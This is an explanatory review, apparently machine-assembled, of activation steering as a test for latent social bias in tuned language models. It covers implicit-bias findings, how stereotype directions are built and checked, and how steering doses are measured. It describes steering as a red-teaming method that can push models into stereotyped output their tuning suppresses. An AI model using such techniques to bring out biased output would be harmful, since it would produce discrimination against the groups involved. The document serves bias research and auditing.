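# Activation steering as a test for latent bias in tuned language models

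## The question and the idea behind the test

A language model tuned to be helpful and harmless will usually reject a stereotype when asked about it. The same model may still follow the stereotype in a task that never raises the subject, such as pairing words with names or recommending people for jobs. Activation steering is one proposed way to investigate this mismatch. Researchers find a direction in the model's internal computation that is associated with a social attitude, push the computation along it while the model runs, and record how large a push brings biased output back. They hope this will measure latent bias, a disposition to biased output that remains in the model but does not show in its ordinary answers.

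Developers build a tuned language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights (the billions of stored numbers that define it) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting base model continues text, and because people write stereotypes down, some of its continuations are stereotyped. The second stage is tuning. In instruction training, the model learns from example requests with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare its answers, and the algorithm makes the preferred kind more likely; reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known method. The result is the tuned model that the public uses in a chat window. Both stages alter the same weights, so nobody can simply inspect them and separate what pretraining put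 in from what tuning changed.

### The gap between explicit and implicit bias

Explicit bias appears in what a model says when someone asks it directly about a group or a stereotype. Implicit bias appears in the model's associations or decisions when it isn't asked about bias directly. The distinction comes from psychology, where the Implicit Association Test times how quickly people sort words into categories. People with egalitarian views often still sort faster when they press the same key for unpleasant words and a marginalised group.

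Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the idea to language models, which have no useful reaction times. They first gave GPT-4 a standard benchmark of questions whose accompanying text doesn't give the answer, so a biased reader might guess from somebody's race. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Then they gave it eight pleasant words, such as "marvelous", and eight unpleasant ones, such as "agony", and told it to write "black" or "white" after each. It wrote "white" after every pleasant word and "black" after every unpleasant one.

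The score for an answer like this is the share of the words given to one group that fit the stereotype, plus the same share for the other group, minus 1. An even split scores 0, and GPT-4's answer scores 1, the maximum. Across eight tuned models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also found bias in decisions, where GPT-4 tended to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary's job and a white one for an executive's. Within GPT-4, one extra point on the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. However, the decision tasks copied the content of the word lists, which makes a link between the two easier to find.

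An earlier experiment left race out of the prompt. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) described a hypothetical trial in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the defendant spoke African American English and 62.1% of the time when the defendant spoke standard American English. The paper also compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named explicitly. For adjectives linked to the dialect, it stayed near −1.1, with no significant change. The comparison is loose because GPT-3.5 is a later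 model and may differ from GPT-3 in other ways, and all the models in it are now old.

Newer models still show the gap, though less uniformly. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test for fifteen stereotypes on GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and found average scores between 0.41 and 0.59. When Claude reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which replaced GPT-4.1 in that condition, scored 0.13. The scores for Gemini and Llama hardly changed. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven models showed no bias when asked explicitly, but then assigned the negative words to "transgender" in most categories. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports that all eight open-weight models it compared (models whose weights anyone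 can download) were more biased when a question only implied a person's group than when it named the group, at least when the text left the answer open. The commercial models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so those now on sale may behave differently.

The recent evidence on dialect is messier. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) measured how likely ten open-weight models were to describe a tenant, neighbour or roommate with particular adjectives. African American English raised the probability of negative adjectives such as "shady", but the average effect was small (a Cohen's d of 0.18) and only modestly larger than the effect of changing the person from one who likes red to one who likes blue. In the roommate setting, the dialect made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely, which would be odd for a stereotype. *Side-by-side Comparison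 Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three tuned models and found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it did not, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. So there is good evidence that passing an explicit test does not show a model is unbiased, but weaker evidence that tuned models generally have hidden prejudices that explicit tests miss.

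### Activations and steering

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers: 4,096 of them in Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, together with the lists at earlier tokens, computes something, and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the list on its way into layer $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is what that layer contributes, then

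$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + u_\ell.$$

This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change with the text.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so we can talk about directions between such lists. Suppose that activations for stereotyped sentences lie, on average, to one side of the activations for matching anti-stereotyped ones. The direction $v$ from the anti-stereotyped average to the stereotyped average is then associated with the stereotype. Steering replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at some layer while the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the activation towards the stereotype, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes it away. Steering doesn't change the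 weights, so the model behaves as before once the push is removed. The dose is the size of the push relative to the normal size or range of the activations it changes.

### Two claims about a small push

Lu and Rimsky (2024), in *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering*, present the test as a form of red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weak points. They reason that if a small perturbation of the model can produce unwanted behaviour, the model is not robust, and some inputs may produce the same behaviour. A model that easily gives biased responses under steering may therefore be unfit for sensitive uses.

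This is a fairly modest claim about robustness. It concerns how close the tuned model's ordinary state is to one that produces biased output, not how it got there. It assumes that some real prompt moves the activations in roughly the same way as steering does. Users can't apply a steering vector through a chat window, and there may be steered states that no prompt reaches, so Lu and Rimsky seem about right to write only that the model "may" show the behaviour.

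People often make a stronger claim as well, that a small dose shows tuning left the disposition in place. The commentary *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) makes the general version of this claim without referring to steering. It argues that alignment training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer while the biased association stays intact and drives the model's decisions. This is a claim about what one stage of training did to the product of an earlier stage. To support it by steering, a researcher would need to know how the base model responds to the same steering and how large a dose it takes to get biased output from a model without the disposition. A low threshold dose in the tuned model (the smallest dose at which biased output reaches a level fixed in advance) doesn't provide either piece of information.

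Either of the two claims can also be true without the other. Tuning might have erased an association that a small push can restore, in which case the model would be fragile even though the disposition was gone. Or tuning might have left the disposition intact but added a refusal so strong that only a huge push overcomes it. The model would then look robust while keeping everything it learned in pretraining.

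### Three things tuning might have done

What steering should produce depends on what happened to the association during tuning.

Tuning might have removed the bias, so that mentioning the group no longer makes the stereotyped trait more likely, either inside the model or in its answers. In that case, a push along the base model's stereotype direction should have little effect on the tuned model, no more than a random push of the same size, until the dose is so large that the output becomes incoherent. The base model should respond readily to the same push. Removal is hard to establish, though, because a model has to represent stereotypes to recognise and reject them. Bai and colleagues similarly say that a model with no measurable bias might be unable to detect stereotypes at all. A direction computed afresh in the tuned model could simply mark text as stereotyped, and a push along it could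 then produce stereotyped text even if the model has no bias of its own. Bai and colleagues hypothesise that tuning may have erased some information from smaller models, which scored lower on their word test, while larger ones retained it. They also note that larger models can handle more complex representations.

Tuning might instead leave the association in place but weaken its influence on the output. Mentioning the group would still activate the trait in the middle layers, but later layers would give it less weight. Steering should then bring bias back gradually. On a dose-response curve, which plots the rate of biased output against dose, the tuned model would start lower than the base model, rise without a sudden jump, and need a larger dose to reach the same rate. Subtracting the direction should also reduce any bias the tuned model still shows on implicit tasks.

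The remaining possibility is that tuning left the association intact and added a refusal that hides it. Steering towards the stereotype would then produce refusals at first, as happened when Lu and Rimsky steered Llama 2 7B Chat, and biased answers would appear abruptly once the steering was strong enough to overcome the refusal. On prompts that don't trigger a refusal, very little steering, or none, should be enough to produce biased answers. The models Bai and colleagues tested declined to answer about 20% of the decision questions and none of the word lists, which fits this account well because a request to sort sixteen words does not look much like a request for an opinion about race.

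*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found a case where tuning increased bias, contrary to the assumption made so far. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after tuning, a much cleaner comparison than GPT-3 against GPT-3.5. On explicit questions about whether "black" goes with negative things, biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to make the pairings itself, the share that put "black" with the negative item rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where chance would give 50%. With names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the tuned model's figure was 38.5%, below chance.

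Sun and colleagues explain the rise with a variant of the refusal account: when the context is vague, the tuned model treats "black" and "white" as colours, so it doesn't apply its safeguards against racism. If they are right, some of that 91.4% may reflect associations with colour words more than with people, and the same may be true of GPT-4's sixteen words. Bai and colleagues themselves found weaker bias for African names than for the word "black".

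### Why look inside the model

These examples also show why an internal test is appealing, since a questionnaire's results depend heavily on how the questions are asked. Hofmann and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt can shift a model's predictions unpredictably, so they used several. When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 only whether female students should study science, 91% of its answers were yes, but when it had to send one student to science and another to humanities, it tended to send the men to science. Kondapally and colleagues found that bias grew when the model rated two texts side by side instead of one at a time.

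It is also unclear what the word test measures. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports a word association test of this kind in which people matched names with words from a Dutch street variety or from standard Dutch. Their answers were strongly stereotyped, with an average score of 0.84, and naming the language variety and the social groups outright did not change the scores. The study concludes that the test mostly picks up attitudes people would report anyway, which is a reason to be cautious about calling the model version a test of implicit bias.

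Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations for every prompt, and the vector's size can be stated as a number. Researchers do not have to disguise the topic to get past a rehearsed answer. However, they need a model whose activations they can read and change, whereas Bai and colleagues designed their tests for commercial models whose internals are closed. Wording also still matters in steering, because the output consists of answers to particular prompts, and the vector's direction can depend on which sentences researchers write or choose to derive it from.

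## How an attitude direction is built and what it stands for

An attitude direction is a direction in a model's activation space that researchers have tied to a social attitude. They usually build one by comparing two sets of texts. If one set expresses a stereotype and the other contradicts it, the result is a stereotype direction. If the sets concern two social groups, such as women and men, the result is a group direction. The direction reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets, including unintended differences.

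### Difference in means

The most common method is difference in means. Researchers choose a set $S$ of stereotyped texts and a set $T$ of anti-stereotyped ones, run the model on each text, and record the activation at one layer and one token, usually the last. They average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. If $h(x)$ is the recorded activation for text $x$, the direction is

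$$v = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x),$$

where $|S|$ and $|T|$ are the numbers of texts in the sets.

Suppose a model had only three numbers in each activation, and it read two multiple-choice questions, each once with the stereotyped answer and once with the anti-stereotyped one:

| Question | Answer | Letter | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stereotyped | A | (4, 2, 3) |
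| 1 | anti-stereotyped | B | (1, 2, 1) |
| 2 | stereotyped | A | (6, 5, 3) |
| 2 | anti-stereotyped | B | (1, 5, 1) |

The stereotyped average is (5, 3.5, 3) and the anti-stereotyped average is (1, 3.5, 1), so $v$ = (4, 0, 2). In this invented model, the second number depends on the question's topic and cancels because both answers follow the same question. The third number depends only on the answer letter, and it doesn't cancel because the stereotyped answer was A both times. Steering along $v$ would therefore push the model partly towards the stereotype and partly towards the letter A.

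Swapping the letters in question 2 fixes this. The activations for that question become (6, 5, 1) for the stereotyped answer and (1, 5, 3) for the other. The averages become (5, 3.5, 2) and (1, 3.5, 2), so $v$ is (4, 0, 0). In a real model, nobody knows in advance which of the thousands of numbers depend on the letter, and most depend on several things at once, so researchers have to balance the texts rather than correct the vector by hand.

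### What gets in besides the stereotype

Lu and Rimsky built their directions mainly from StereoSet, a dataset of sentences that can be completed in a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or a meaningless way. For example, "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" has the completions "soft", "determined" and "fish". Dropping "fish" and offering "soft" as A and "determined" as B turns this into an A/B question. The model then processes the question twice, once ending in answer A and once in answer B, and the difference between the two activations is averaged with the differences from the other questions.

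Pairing removes anything the two prompts share, such as the topic in the invented example. Lu and Rimsky argue that this clears away the noise of the context and leaves only the bias, but other differences between the two answers also remain. The letter changes, and so does the word it stands for. "Soft" differs from "determined" in more than its fit with a stereotype about girls.

The answer letter is a serious problem because it can produce a working direction by itself. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes vectors built only from the position where a model was about to place the correct answer. Adding one consistently moved the activations towards the target position. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that some vectors built from multiple-choice pairs steered better when the intended answer was A, and others when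 it was B. On some inputs the vectors had the opposite of the intended effect. Those vectors were for behaviours such as accepting correction, not for stereotypes, but the question format was the same.

The content of the answers can also make a direction misleading. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from BBQ, a benchmark that asks about two people from different groups and usually offers "not enough information" as a third option. In one pair of prompts, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting planned, and the question is who forgot about it. The biased prompt ends with the letter for the 58-year-old, and the unbiased one ends with the letter for "not enough information". The pair therefore contrasts a stereotyped answer with declining to answer, so the resulting direction may reflect declining more than age.

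Using ordinary prose avoids the letters but introduces differences in tone. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 500 short paragraphs expressing a stereotype, for example that people from some country are always late, and then an unbiased counterpart for each. A paragraph that disparages a nation is likely to be more negative throughout than its counterpart. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) contrasted instructions such as "You are very accepting" and "You are very prejudiced", each followed by the same writing task. However, a model told to be prejudiced is playing a role, and the direction may mostly encode that role.

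Siddique and colleagues also showed how much the choice of texts matters. For each of nine kinds of bias, they tried 50 sets of contrasting prompts and kept the set that gave the best accuracy on BBQ. Averaging the nine resulting vectors raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B from 53.6% to 69.3%. Using the same method to compute one vector from all the prompts pooled together lowered the same model's accuracy to 40.5%.

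Researchers building a direction for a social group often can't find texts that differ only in the group. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, built a race direction from sentences in African American English and in the English typical of white Americans. Some were tweets with human translations, and others were machine translations of instructions written for language models. A direction built from such sentences could represent dialect, informality or race, and the model often associated a sentence with a different group from its label.

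### Other ways to find a direction

Difference in means gives every text the same weight, however faintly it suggests the group or stereotype. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, proposed a weighted mean difference that relies on the model's own judgement instead. They asked the model which gender a sentence described and scored each sentence by

$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male}),$$

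the difference between the probabilities of the two answers. Sentences scoring between −0.05 and 0.05 counted as neutral. With $\bar h_0$ as the average activation for neutral sentences, the feminine side of the direction is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} s_x\,(h(x) - \bar h_0)}{\sum_{x \in F} s_x},$$

where $F$ is the set of sentences scoring above 0.05. The masculine side $v_M$ has the same form. Each side is then a weighted average, in which strongly gendered sentences count for more. The final direction is $v_F/\lVert v_F\rVert - v_M/\lVert v_M\rVert$, the difference after rescaling both sides to length 1. Without the rescaling, the neutral average would cancel in the subtraction. With it, feminine and masculine texts have equal influence even if one set lies much further from neutral.

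The weighted method assumes that the model's answer about gender tracks how strongly it represents gender internally, and that neutral text marks a sensible midpoint. To compare it with plain difference in means, Cyberey and colleagues measured how far each new sentence's activation lay along the direction (its projection) and correlated that with the sentence's score. The weighted method did better in six of eight models and about equally well in the other two. In Qwen 7B, the correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.88. But the weights come from the same kind of score that the test uses, which somewhat favors the weighted method.

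A trained classifier offers another route. Researchers fit a formula of the form

$$\hat y = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so that $\hat y$ predicts which set an activation $h$ came from. The weights $w$ then serve as the direction. This assumes that a flat boundary separates the sets. It also finds the direction that best tells them apart, which can differ from the line between their averages, since the fit will favour small, reliable differences over large, noisy ones. In *FairSteer*, Li and colleagues used both methods, with a classifier to detect when an answer was about to be biased and a mean difference from 110 pairs to correct it. They labelled an answer unbiased if it was the neutral one, so a classifier could do well on their BBQ questions by detecting that the model was about to decline.

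Siddique and colleagues instead used principal components, a standard way of finding the main axes along which data vary. They subtracted the activations within each pair, stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix $X$, and took the unit vector $w$ that maximises $\lVert Xw\rVert^2$. If the pairs differ in much the same way, $w$ lies close to the mean difference. Otherwise, $w$ points along whichever difference is largest, and researchers using the method assume that this is the attitude. The formula also gives the same value for $w$ and $-w$, so researchers have to decide separately which direction is the biased one.

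Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found that in one case the method used to build the direction determined whether removing it lowered or raised the rate of stereotyped answers. On BBQ questions about age, Qwen2.5-7B chose the stereotyped answer 51% of the time. Removing the mean-difference direction from its activations lowered this to 43%, while removing a principal-component direction raised it to 54%. The ambiguous sign of a principal component can't explain the rise, because removing a direction has the same effect whichever way the vector points.

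The last option is a sparse autoencoder, a separate, smaller network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. These directions are called features. Some features respond to recognisable subjects, so a researcher might push along one that responds to gender stereotypes, if the list has one. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) notes that features can be only weakly related to the target, respond to several unrelated things, or be active on too much text. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) describes a compromise that keeps the mean difference but subtracts features that look spurious and adds relevant ones missing from the original texts.

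*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found that running a finished direction directly through a sparse autoencoder doesn't show which features make it up. The seven steering vectors it examined all had lengths outside the range of the model's ordinary activations. The autoencoder gave nearly the same top features for each of them as for a vector of zeros, so those features reflected the autoencoder's built-in offset rather than the vectors.

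All these methods also produce a single direction. In their 2026 audit, Cyberey and colleagues call this a gross oversimplification of gender and race, made for the sake of the experiment, and say that some features in language models need more than one dimension.

### Four things a direction may carry

Even a direction free of letters and stray topic words could represent several things: the group the text mentions, the knowledge that a stereotype about the group exists, agreement with that stereotype, or the tone of offensive text. For example, after steering, the model might blame the 58-year-old in the question about the 58-year-old, the 28-year-old and the forgotten meeting.

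| What the direction carries | What the push does | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Which group is mentioned | Makes the older person's age more prominent | Age can affect the answer |
| Knowledge of the stereotype | Makes the idea of forgetful older people more prominent | The model can recognise the stereotype |
| Agreement with the stereotype | Makes the model treat older people as forgetful | The push produced the attitude, which may or may not have been there before |
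| Offensive tone | Makes the model harsher about people in general | Little about age, since it might as easily have insulted the 28-year-old |

A biased answer after steering doesn't by itself show that the model had a suppressed attitude. A researcher would have to ask further questions to find out what the direction represents. If it represents agreement with the stereotype, steering should also affect answers to other questions about older people's memory, but not make the model blame them for things outside the stereotype. If it represents tone, answers to questions with no stereotype in them should also get nastier. Asking the model what people commonly believe about older workers, and separately what is true of them, could help distinguish knowledge of the stereotype from agreement with it.

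An experiment by Sun and colleagues is good evidence that pushing a model to notice a group can have the opposite effect from pushing it to endorse a stereotype. They took Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations for "black" and "white" from a prompt that was plainly about race and substituted them for the activations of the same words in word-pairing tasks. The share of answers that paired "black" with the negative item fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. It should have risen if the change had pushed the model towards agreeing with racial stereotypes. Making race more prominent apparently triggered the model's safeguards. The experiment covered only one fairly small model, and it replaced activations rather than adding a vector.

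Some evidence also suggests that stereotype directions from tuned models represent something more general than a particular stereotype. Lu and Rimsky compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the gender and race directions had a cosine of about 0.8, well above that in the base model. Stereotypes about women and about racial groups differ somewhat in content, so a large shared part could be something like "text that deserves a refusal", as Lu and Rimsky suggest. It may also partly reflect the shared A/B format, but the base model's directions used the same format, so this can't easily explain the increase.

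### Checking a direction before using it

The simplest check is whether the direction separates texts that were not used to build it. In the invented example, where $v$ = (4, 0, 0), a new stereotyped answer with the activation (5, 4, 3) has a projection of 5, which equals the stereotyped average, while the anti-stereotyped average is 1. Lu and Rimsky plotted the activations in two dimensions and saw relatively good separation for gender and race, but they had built the vectors from those same activations, so the plot is a weak test. In *FairSteer*, Li and colleagues held back a fifth of their examples, and their classifier was more than 90% accurate on these from layer 14 onwards in Mistral 7B.

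How researchers divide the texts also matters. BBQ contains many questions made from the same template by changing details, so a random split can put near-copies on both sides of the split. In *Beyond Bias Scores*, Li and colleagues avoided this by keeping all the questions from a template on the same side. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes a particularly careful division of a dialect dataset, which uses 1,200 sentences for choosing the layer, 7,000 pairs for computing the direction, 1,000 for tuning the steering strength and 2,000 for the final test.

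Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that simple measures of separation correlate strongly with how well a direction steers, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In a synthetic experiment where they knew the true direction, directions with better separation also matched it more closely. It therefore makes sense to discard directions that separate the sets poorly. But good separation doesn't show what a direction represents, since an answer letter that isn't balanced across the sets would also separate them perfectly.

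A second dataset can help show whether a direction comes from the quirks of one set of texts. If it does, a direction built from different texts about the same subject should point elsewhere. Cyberey and colleagues built two race directions in this way for their 2026 audit, and they pointed broadly the same way. To check their gender direction, they had each of four models complete a sentence about the gender of a person with a given first name, then compared the projection onto that direction with the share of American babies given that name who were girls. The correlations were between 0.70 and 0.82. This fairly strongly supports the view that the direction represents gender, but it is not evidence of any attitude towards women or men.

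The choice of layer can change what the direction does. Many researchers use the layer where separation or steering works best. In *FairSteer* this was always between layers 13 and 15, near the middle of the models. The weighted method of Cyberey and colleagues chose much later layers, such as 25 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Their activations come from the point where the model is about to name a gender, so a direction from a late layer might be close to a preference for the word "female" over "male". In *Beyond Bias Scores*, removing the mean-difference direction at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B mostly changed how often the model answered, while removing it at layer 2, at half the strength, mostly changed which person it chose. The token position raises similar problems, since at the last token of an A/B prompt, for example, the model has just read the answer letter.

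### Predicting bias and causing it

A direction can predict biased answers without influencing them. In the first version of the invented example, the third number was 3 for every stereotyped answer and 1 for every other answer, so it predicted the stereotype perfectly. But pushing along that direction would only make the model more likely to say "A". To find out whether a direction causes bias, researchers have to push along it and see whether the answers change in the expected way, and by more than they do under a push of the same size in a random direction.

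The clearest failure of this test for a stereotype direction comes from *Beyond Bias Scores*. Li and colleagues computed the mean difference between Qwen2.5-7B's activations for stereotyped and non-stereotyped answers. They also used the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the activations would alter each answer's score, to find the direction that most favours the non-stereotyped answer over the stereotyped one. The average cosine between the two directions was −0.016, so they were nearly orthogonal. Removing the mean difference mainly made the model choose "unknown", including on 20.8% of 1,500 questions whose text gave the answer. On questions about religion, accuracy fell from 48% to 8%. The intervention still looked successful because BBQ's usual bias score for questions whose text doesn't give the answer also falls when a model chooses "unknown" more often.

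Li and colleagues call this setting a stress test. At the strength they used, removing the direction also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text. In Llama 3.2 3B, the same method hardly changed how often the model answered but reduced its preference for stereotyped answers in all six categories tested. Across 99 combinations of settings, changes in the answer rate accounted for more than half the effect in only 17%. StereoSet didn't have this problem, because its third option is an unrelated sentence rather than a way of declining. So difference in means can find a direction that affects bias, but a researcher can't assume it has done so in a new model.

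Choosing a direction by its gradient avoids some of this. On new BBQ templates, a gradient-based direction disturbed the answer rate about a fourteenth as much as the mean difference did and changed the preference four times as much, although both changes in preference were small. Its weakness as a test for latent bias is that researchers choose it because steering along it should change the answer. When the answer does change, they therefore learn little about whether the model uses that direction without steering.

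## How the dose is applied and measured

To test whether a direction causes biased answers, researchers have to decide how to steer along it and how strongly. A vector that has no effect at a low strength may produce stereotypes at a higher one and strings of punctuation above that. A reported dose is hard to interpret without the formula used to apply it and the size of the activations it changed.

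### Adding, recentring and clamping

The simplest intervention is addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add the same vector at every token of the prompt. Other researchers steer only at the last token, which alters much less of the computation for the same $\alpha$.

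Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, wherever it started. Suppose neutral text has a projection of 3 along a direction where higher values are more stereotyped, and two prompts have projections of 5 and 1. A push of 2 moves them to 7 and 3. The first prompt is now 4 above neutral, while the second has only reached neutral.

In their 2026 audit, Cyberey and colleagues remove the existing component before adding anything:

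$$h' = (h - \rho\,\hat v) + \lambda v, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar h_0)\cdot \hat v.$$

The vector $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1, and $\bar h_0$ is the average activation for neutral texts, so $\rho$ is the prompt's distance from neutral along the direction. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat v$ brings every prompt to the neutral point, and $\lambda v$ then moves it a set distance away. Recentring therefore lets researchers choose where a prompt ends up, whereas addition lets them choose how far it moves. In the example, $\rho$ is 2 for one prompt and −2 for the other. If $v$ has length 2 and $\lambda$ is 1, both prompts end at 5, so the first hasn't moved and the second has moved by 4.

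Recentring makes prompts easier to compare, but setting $\lambda$ to 0 then gives a neutralised model rather than the ordinary one, so researchers have to run the unsteered model separately to get a baseline. Recentring also removes whatever the prompt implied about the group, which a latent bias might depend on.

Clamping applies to the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder gives each feature a value at each token, and clamping forces that value to a chosen number $c$. If $a(h)$ is the feature's current value and $d$ is its direction, one common way to write this is

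$$h' = h + (c - a(h))\,d.$$

Clamping sets a feature's activation to a fixed value, so clamping a feature from 2 to 10 adds $8d$, where $d$ is the feature's vector, and clamping one that is already at 10 adds nothing. Anthropic demonstrated the method on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for features that make GPT-4o give malicious answers, but they added a multiple of each feature's vector instead of clamping. "Strength 10" can therefore mean adding $10d$ in one study and setting the feature's activation to 10 in another.

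### From a coefficient to a dose

The coefficient $\alpha$ means nothing by itself because it depends on the length of $v$. A coefficient of 2 with a vector of length 10 gives the same push as a coefficient of 20 with a vector of length 1. The size of the activations matters too, since a push of 20 is large for an activation of length 50 and small for one of length 1,000. Dividing the push by the typical activation gives a dose that takes account of both:

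$$\text{dose} = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v\rVert}{\text{typical } \lVert h\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length, or norm, of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers).

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, provide figures for a worked example. They steered small Llama models to emphasise particular values, such as social justice, when answering questions about climate. Their directions had length 1. A dose of about 15% took a coefficient of about 20 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 26 in Llama 3.2 3B. Dividing each coefficient by 0.15 gives typical activation lengths of about 133 and 173, and from these we can convert any other coefficient:

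| Model | Coefficient | Typical activation length | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 133 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 133 | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 173 | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26 | 173 | 15% |

A researcher who used a coefficient of 20 in both models would give the smaller model a lower dose and might wrongly conclude that it was harder to steer.

Pan and colleagues couldn't distinguish the effect of a dose of about 3.8% from chance variation. They took 15% from earlier steering work as an effective dose, but their own trials support it only loosely. In the 8B model, a judge model chose the steered answer for its emphasis on the target value in 57.5% of comparisons at a dose of 15%, but in only 45% at doses of about 11% and 19%, where chance is 50%. Each trial used just 20 questions, and they warn that a swing of 10 points between neighbouring doses is within the noise.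 In the 3B model, the figure for plain addition rose steadily from 62.5% at about 9% to 74.4% at about 26%. A dose of 15% is therefore a reasonable starting point, but these trials don't show that it works across language models, and they did not involve bias.

Raw coefficients can differ between models by far more than this. In the July preprint *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) needed a top dose of 13 for one model and 4,096 for another to cover their dose-response curves.

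Activation length also varies between layers of the same model. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer individual features before models refused more requests. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the typical activation length was about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. They report that the same coefficients steered about 2.5 times more strongly at layer 24, and they attribute the incoherent output there to this difference. But if the steering strength grew in proportion to activation length, the dose relative to that length was the same at both layers, and something else about layer 24 may have caused the incoherence.

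Activation length isn't always the best measure of dose, because most of it may have nothing to do with the attitude. Suppose that ordinary texts differ by 4 units along a gender direction in a model whose activations have length 133. A push of 20 is 15% of the activation length but five times the ordinary range of gender. Cyberey and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling $v$ on held-out texts so that values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 cover the range of the concept the model normally represents. They acknowledge that those texts may not be representative of the prompts in the audit. It would make sense to report the size of the push relative to both activation length and the ordinary range. The ratio to activation length also gives the size to use for a matched random direction.

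### How output should change with the dose

Taimeskhanov and colleagues offer the first theoretical analysis of steering strength. They prove their results for a model far simpler than a real language model. In this model, each context has its own vector $h$, which training can set freely, and a single matrix $W$ turns $h$ into a score for every token, with no layers in between.

The training data are simple too, with a vocabulary divided into separate concepts, such as lower-case letters and capitals, and only one concept in each context. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept. The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly, and $v$ is a difference in means. Taimeskhanov and colleagues admit that this setup isn't realistic, since real contexts mix concepts, and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed set of words. The last point certainly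 applies to stereotypes.

Adding $\alpha v$ changes the scores from $Wh$ to $Wh + \alpha Wv$, so each token's score moves in a straight line as $\alpha$ grows. Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, the rate for token $z$ is

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c \in P} \log p(z \mid c) \;-\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_{c \in N} \log p(z \mid c),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the sets of contexts with and without the target concept, each of size $q$. $M(z)$ is high if the token is much more likely in contexts that have the concept. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the steered probability is

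$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}.$$

A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the average for the tokens the model is currently likely to produce. But steering raises that average, because it shifts probability towards tokens with high $M$. The average eventually exceeds the $M$ of almost every token, and a token's probability falls once this happens. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep gaining probability, while those with the lowest lose it from the start.

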